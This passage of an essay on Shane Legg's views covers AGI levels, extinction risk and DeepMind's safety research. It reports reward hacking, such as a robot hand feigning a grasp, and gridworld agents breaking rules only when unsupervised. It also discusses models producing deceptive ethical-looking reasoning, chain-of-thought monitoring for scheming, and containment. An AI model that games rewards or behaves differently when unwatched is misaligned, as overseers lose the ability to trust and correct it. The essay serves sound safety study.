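Legg had taken human ability as the reference point, so he needed a way to compare machines with it. Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality separately. Their lowest performance level, Emerging, means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Competent, Expert and Exceptional mean at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and Superhuman means better than everyone. AlphaFold, for example, is superhuman but narrow. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI", because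 the chatbots were competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

They say that Competent AGI best matches Legg's own definition, but a system could reach that level and still fail the test Legg described in December 2025. The level requires a system to equal the median skilled adult on *most* cognitive tasks, whereas the test takes typical people as its standard and allows no failures. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) proposed five degrees of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that the earlier scheme allows only "narrow" or "general", which is a reasonable complaint about a framework meant to track gradual progress.

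Burnell and colleagues replace the single rating with a profile of ten faculties. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and would count a score below the median on even one faculty as a significant weakness. That is closer to Legg's strict test. They also report large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. The gap in learning matters most here because one of the main weaknesses Legg named in December 2025 was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills over an extended period, as a new employee does. In October 2026 Hassabis was predicting AGI by 2028 or 2029, but 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind still had several technical limits to overcome.

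### Would any success have fitted?

Legg explained his early confidence by saying that growing computing power and data would lead people to "scalable algorithms". A sceptic can fairly object that this explanation fits almost any success, because Legg could also have called deep belief networks or evolved programs scalable if either had become the leading approach. AIXI's combination of prediction, search and reward is similarly broad, and covers most of what anyone would call an agent.

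Legg's claim could still have been wrong, for example if the first widely capable systems had come from the long-running approach of writing down knowledge by hand as rules and logical statements. He deserves credit for expecting learning to succeed, but not for foreseeing the specific method. His more specific statements in 2009, about deep belief networks and the usefulness of neuroscience, held up less well than his general ones. The gaps he listed in 2023 were also specific and have held up much better, but by then he had working language models to examine.

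### Beyond human level

Kruel also asked how quickly a human-level machine might make itself far more intelligent. Legg thought it more likely that the people who understood the machine would first scale it up well beyond human ability, and that it would then probably improve itself. He would not guess how fast it would improve. It might be very fast, or it might be impossible because even the best algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power.

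Developers now use AI to help write the software behind their next models, which blurs Legg's distinction between the team and the machine. He told Fry that within a few years, 20 software engineers with advanced AI tools might do a job that had needed 100. That still leaves people in charge of the work, as he expected in 2011, but the machine contributes well before it reaches human level.

Legg has become more definite that intelligence can go beyond the human level. He told Fry that the brain weighs a few pounds, runs on about 20 watts, and sends signals at 100 to 200 hertz and about 30 metres per second. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds and draw 200 megawatts, with channels running at 10 billion hertz and signals moving at up to the speed of light. These figures are roughly a million to a hundred million times higher than the brain's, so he thinks human intelligence is "absolutely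 not" the upper limit. The comparison makes it hard to believe that the brain is the best possible thinking machine, but it does not show how much more intelligence the extra resources would produce, a doubt Legg had raised with Kruel. He still partly holds that doubt, and told Fry that computational complexity might keep a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things.

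## How dangerous it is and what to do about it

Legg worried about the dangers of advanced AI well before he founded DeepMind. But he doubted, partly for mathematical reasons, the best-known plan for avoiding them, which was Friendly AI, the Singularity Institute's programme for provably safe AI.

### Can anyone prove an AI safe?

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proved that a simple program cannot learn to predict every computable sequence of bits up to a high level of complexity. He measured complexity by K, the same program length that appears in the universal intelligence formula. For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of what *p* predicts, so *p* never learns it. A program can produce this sequence by running *p* and flipping each prediction, so the sequence's complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is a small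 constant. If *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*, and therefore K(p) > n − c.

Legg also showed that such predictors exist, but that beyond a certain *n* mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program is one. Suppose they could do so for *n* = 1,000,000. A search program could then go through all possible proofs in order and print the first program proven to be such a predictor. The search program would need only some fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. If the instructions are much shorter than a million bits, the search program is a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. Legg concluded that incompleteness, Kurt Gödel's discovery that some true statements have no proof, limits the mathematical study of "intelligent systems in general".

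In blog posts the same year, Legg tried to extend this argument to Friendly AI. A commenter on the blog Nintil summarised his idea as saying that nobody can prove an AI is both powerful and safe, because nobody can prove it is powerful. Nintil's author notes that Legg's proof sketch turned out not to be solid. The commenter pointed out that researchers might still prove that a system is safe if it is powerful, which does not require proving that it is powerful. He added that people trust laptops not to burst into flames without proof. Legg's theorem about prediction stands, but it does not show that Friendly AI is impossible.

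At the end of his 2008 thesis, Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that if we "carefully prepare for this possibility in advance" we might avert disaster and bring about great prosperity.

### The Halloween scenario

Legg ended his Birkbeck talk on 31 October 2009 with a slide on what he called the Halloween scenario, set in the early 2020s. Most of the scenario can now be checked. Wood recorded its three assumptions, the two conclusions Legg drew from them, and the problem they led to.

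| Legg's slide | What happened |
|---|---|
| Desktop computers with a petaflop of power (10^15 operations per second) are widely available | Too early. The fastest consumer graphics card of 2022 reached about a twelfth of this in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and several times more in the cruder arithmetic that neural networks can use |
| Researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks | They had powerful algorithms, but had mostly moved on to other kinds of network |
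| Researchers understand the brain's reinforcement learning fairly well | Developers did not need them to |
| Many groups are working on brain-like AGI | Many groups were working towards AGI, few of them with brain-like designs |
| Some groups show promising results and get access to exaflop supercomputers (10^18 operations per second) | Leading companies built or rented computing on this scale themselves |
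| There is no practical theory of Friendly AI | Correct |

Legg warned that algorithms almost at human level on a petaflop computer might suddenly become superintelligent on one a thousand times faster, with unpredictable results. This has not happened. Developers have increased computing power in many steps, releasing models along the way, so people have had more warning than the slide implied. But Legg was right about the missing theory, which is still missing. In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

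Wood considered two responses to the scenario. Researchers could move from other AGI work into Friendly AI, but he thought this would be very hard to arrange because they worked independently in many countries. Or people could look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which seemed reckless to him.

### Backing several teams

Legg had already suggested another response that August, in his blog post "Funding safe AGI". As he understood it, the Singularity Institute thought building AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design could be safe. Goertzel called this the institute's "Scary Idea". In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, he complained that he could not find a clear argument for it and had to construct one himself. The first claim in his reconstruction was that an advanced AGI without a provably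 Friendly design would probably improve itself very rapidly.

Legg objected to the institute's strategy because he thought that "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" meant almost certain failure. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that made no progress and adding new ones. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, and once a team began to make serious progress, it would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

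When Kruel asked him in 2011 whether safety theory should come before AGI, Legg called it "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. He therefore thought an abstract analysis of its dangers would be "very shaky", although researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions. One reader replied that researchers could study a whole class of designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore within it.

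The objection is reasonable in principle, but nobody in 2011 had identified the class that mattered. Much of today's safety research involves examining, testing and training large language models, and could hardly have started before those models existed. The weakness of Legg's plan is that it works only if the gap between serious progress and serious danger is long enough, and if the organisation can make the leading team use it.

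### "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Kruel also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg thought humanity would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part. But he thought it mattered a great deal whether this happened within a year of something like human-level AI or within a million years. For extinction within about a year, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

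Legg's range of 5% to 50% answered a question that assumed someone had built the AI badly, so it is not his overall estimate of the chance of extinction from AI. Someone who thought there was a one-in-five chance of AI being built badly, and saw no danger otherwise, would put the overall chance at 1% to 10%. Legg did not publish his own probability that AI would be built badly. He thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because he expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do it "pretty efficiently".

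He was more definite in ranking the danger, calling AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he admitted knowing little about pathogens. He thought work on AGI risk needed much more money, but that the main obstacle was cultural. He predicted that serious study of the subject would remain fringe until people began to expect human-level AI within their lifetimes, which is roughly what happened. He also feared that once mainstream researchers began to worry, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

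### Safety work at DeepMind

DeepMind hired its first AGI safety researcher in about 2013, three years after its founding. Legg told Patel that the researcher had already published on the subject but would work on it only part-time, because he feared that dropping his other research would hurt his career. Legg also said that DeepMind had "always had an AGI safety group", which seems untrue of its first three years unless the founders count as the group. By 2023 Legg had led the company's technical AGI safety team for years. Rohin Shah now heads AGI safety and alignment there.

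The most influential safety paper Legg co-wrote was *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a collaboration between DeepMind and OpenAI. It dealt with the problem that people often cannot write down a reward for what they want. The researchers showed a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to score behaviour so that its scores predicted the person's choices:

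P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

R_A and R_B are the total scores of the two clips. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time. The agent then learns by trying to raise its score. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. They also found that the method can fail, as when a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

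In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Legg and his co-authors built small two-dimensional puzzles in which an agent could see its reward but not a separate score for behaving safely. In one, a supervisor punished the agent for taking a shortcut, but only when present. Agents trained on the reward learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addressed tasks too difficult for people to judge unaided. It proposed training assistants to do parts of the judging, such as summarising a novel's plot or checking its consistency, and then using their help to train the agent that writes the novel.

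Since these papers, comparisons between answers have become a standard way to turn language models into chatbots, other AI models have begun making many of the comparisons, and safety testers have started working with agents that use real software. DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Legg also co-wrote, sets out two lines of defence against a model with harmful aims. Developers first try to train the model well, with AI systems helping people to judge its work. They also monitor the model and restrict its access in case the training has failed.

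The second of these precautions is in some tension with Legg's 2023 remark to Patel that trying to contain or limit a really capable system was "probably not a winning strategy". But the paper is mainly about systems at the level of the best human experts, so he may still think containment would fail against something much more intelligent.

### A 70% chance of success

In May 2023, Legg signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is consistent with his 2011 ranking but gives no probability. That September, he told TIME there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved alignment by 2028. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims and values their makers intend. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said, and suggested that the solution might look obvious in hindsight.

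At the time, Legg also gave even odds of AGI by 2028. If the two events were independent, the chance of AGI arriving by then with alignment unsolved would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. They probably are not independent, so the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 30% given his figures. An unaligned AGI would not necessarily kill everyone, so the 15% is not a new estimate of the chance of extinction.

Legg argued that researchers had overcome many of the difficulties early writers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not changed their views in response. He was right about understanding, since language models can discuss an ethical dilemma in detail, which few people expected in 2006. But a system may understand a value without acting on it, and most current worry is about how it will act. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, an American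 think tank, told TIME that risks as large as those Legg acknowledged justified halting development.

Experts still disagree about how hard the problem is. Shah told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would by default end up with goals catastrophically different from ours. Geoffrey Irving, whose DeepMind safety research Legg singled out for praise in 2023, is more worried. He discussed the AI companies' safety plans in June 2026 with the podcaster Tom Reed, who summed up the alarming part as the lack of any strong argument that the plans will work. Irving expects a crucial change as models move beyond human intelligence. Given his assessment and the British institute's, the estimate of 70% by 2028 now looks too high, although Legg never defined what would count as a solution.

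### A machine that thinks before it acts

Legg outlined to Patel how he would approach alignment, stressing that this was his own view and "maybe slightly naive". He said that someone facing a difficult ethical decision should calm down, list the options, work out what would follow from each, and ask which is right, rather than do the first thing that comes to mind. He wanted AI systems to do the same. In his view, a language model that simply produced an answer was "blurting out the first thing", like the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. He compared training from feedback to training yourself out of a bad habit, and said it could improve those first reactions but could not correct them all, because there were too many possible situations.

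Legg's proposed system would need a good model of the world, reliable reasoning, and an understanding of ethics at least as good as a very good ethicist's. Society would choose which principles the system should follow. For each decision, it would work through its options step by step while people checked its reasoning. People would also question it at length beforehand to find weaknesses in its understanding.

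Patel objected that the usual worry is about an AI that correctly predicts the effects of its actions but cares about the wrong ones. Legg agreed that people would have to communicate the right values to it. Patel asked how anyone could be confident that a superhuman model would keep those values. Legg replied that a system which consistently based its decisions on them would not undermine them. This may be true, but a system with bad values would have the same reason to keep them. When Patel asked how the system would acquire the right values, Legg said, "Yeah, that's the challenge."

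Patel then pointed out that a model that has read Mao's books also understands Maoist ethics, and asked what would make it follow the ethics people had chosen. Legg proposed specifying the principles and checking that the system followed them at least as consistently as a group of human experts would. Checking might reveal a failure, but his answer does not explain how to instil the principles.

Patel's last objection was that rewarding a model whenever it seems to follow the principles might teach it to deceive. Legg accepted that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects" and thought it more robust to check the reasoning process. But if developers reward reasoning that looks ethical, a model may learn to write ethical-looking reasoning that has little to do with how it reaches its decisions, much as the robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping. People would also have to follow the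 reasoning of a system more intelligent than they are. Legg favoured research in which AI systems debate a decision and help people judge the result. This might help with the problem, but he did not claim it was a complete answer.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

The proposal became more practical when developers released reasoning models, because people can read these models' written chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this as a new and fragile opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Legg co-authored with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. In a talk on the paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that monitoring the chain of thought was promising but that the opportunity "might slip away". He wanted developers to measure how well people could monitor a model and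 to consider the results when training and releasing it.

The DeepMind Institute returned to the subject when it launched in September 2026. One of its first essays, by Shah and his colleague Anca Dragan, is about keeping chains of thought readable so that people can check them for scheming and deception. 凤凰网 reports that they saw a worrying decline in transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep reasoning readable and that regulation might help. They also thought developers could still build more capable models if they designed them to be transparent from the start.

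Shah and Dragan work for one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason to treat their criticism with some caution. The DeepMind Institute states that its essays reflect their authors' ideas rather than Google's official view, so Legg's role as managing editor does not commit him to every claim in them. But his 2023 proposal depends on what Shah and Dragan are defending, because people cannot check a system's ethics in the way he suggested if they cannot read its reasoning.

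### Slowing down

When Patel asked in 2023 whether companies should pause or slow down if their models reached certain capabilities before particular safety measures were ready, Legg called the idea sensible but hard to make concrete. In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a framework of this kind, which sets levels of dangerous capability at which the company should have stronger protections.

In September 2026 Legg told the *Financial Times* that capabilities were advancing "very, very fast" and must not outrun safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just called for the industry to slow, but not pause, the release of its most advanced models. According to Constantin, Legg found this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". 凤凰网 adds that he thought people still had to discuss how to do it. Legg's support was cautious, and neither report mentions a commitment to slow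 Google DeepMind's own releases.

A slowdown would also need to cover more than one country. Manyika, who runs the institute with Legg and Hassabis, told Curi that he did not know how to think about safety country by country. Legg similarly said that a scientific breakthrough might come from China, Japan or the United States.

### Did DeepMind follow the plan of 2009?

In some ways it did. DeepMind pursued several lines of research, and its safety researchers worked alongside the people building the systems instead of waiting for a proof. They still plan in roughly this way. In the interview transcribed in *rohin shah on agi safety*, Shah said his team usually looks three months to five years ahead and does not try to foresee every problem that AI development will raise.

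But DeepMind was only ever one of the teams, not the parent organisation Legg had described. Google and other investors backed many more, and nobody had the authority to drop the careless ones or to make the leading team stop and concentrate on safety. Shah's account to Wiblin also suggests that it would be hard to make a design safe late in its development. A company has to produce a single model that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others.

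In 2011 Legg feared a race, which he expected to begin with companies or governments panicking about the dangers, probably in secret. The race has arrived, but it is an open commercial contest set off by the success of ChatGPT. 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) describes how this forced DeepMind to reconsider language models, after which the laboratory lost much of its freedom to do pure research. Four technology companies planned to spend $670 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Hassabis has admitted that such fierce competition was not what he had planned, and that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully. Governments have joined in too. Google has agreed to let the American military use its AI for any lawful government purpose, although DeepMind had made a ban on military use a condition of its sale in 2014.

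Patel asked Legg whether DeepMind had done more for safety or for capabilities. Legg said it was hard to judge. He thought DeepMind had made AGI safety more respectable by talking about it openly and publishing research. He also said, "I think we have accelerated capabilities", and mentioned that AlphaGo had changed some people's minds about AI. But he said the field was much bigger than one company, and he thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway, because several researchers often reach the same idea at about the same time.

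That is a fair point about individual discoveries, but it leaves out DeepMind's effect on its rivals. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to be the one to develop AGI. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI developed a method of learning from human preferences as safety work, which OpenAI then used to make ChatGPT helpful enough for the public. DeepMind therefore probably accelerated the race by more than the "bit" Legg allowed for, though nobody can say by how many years it shortened the wait for AGI.
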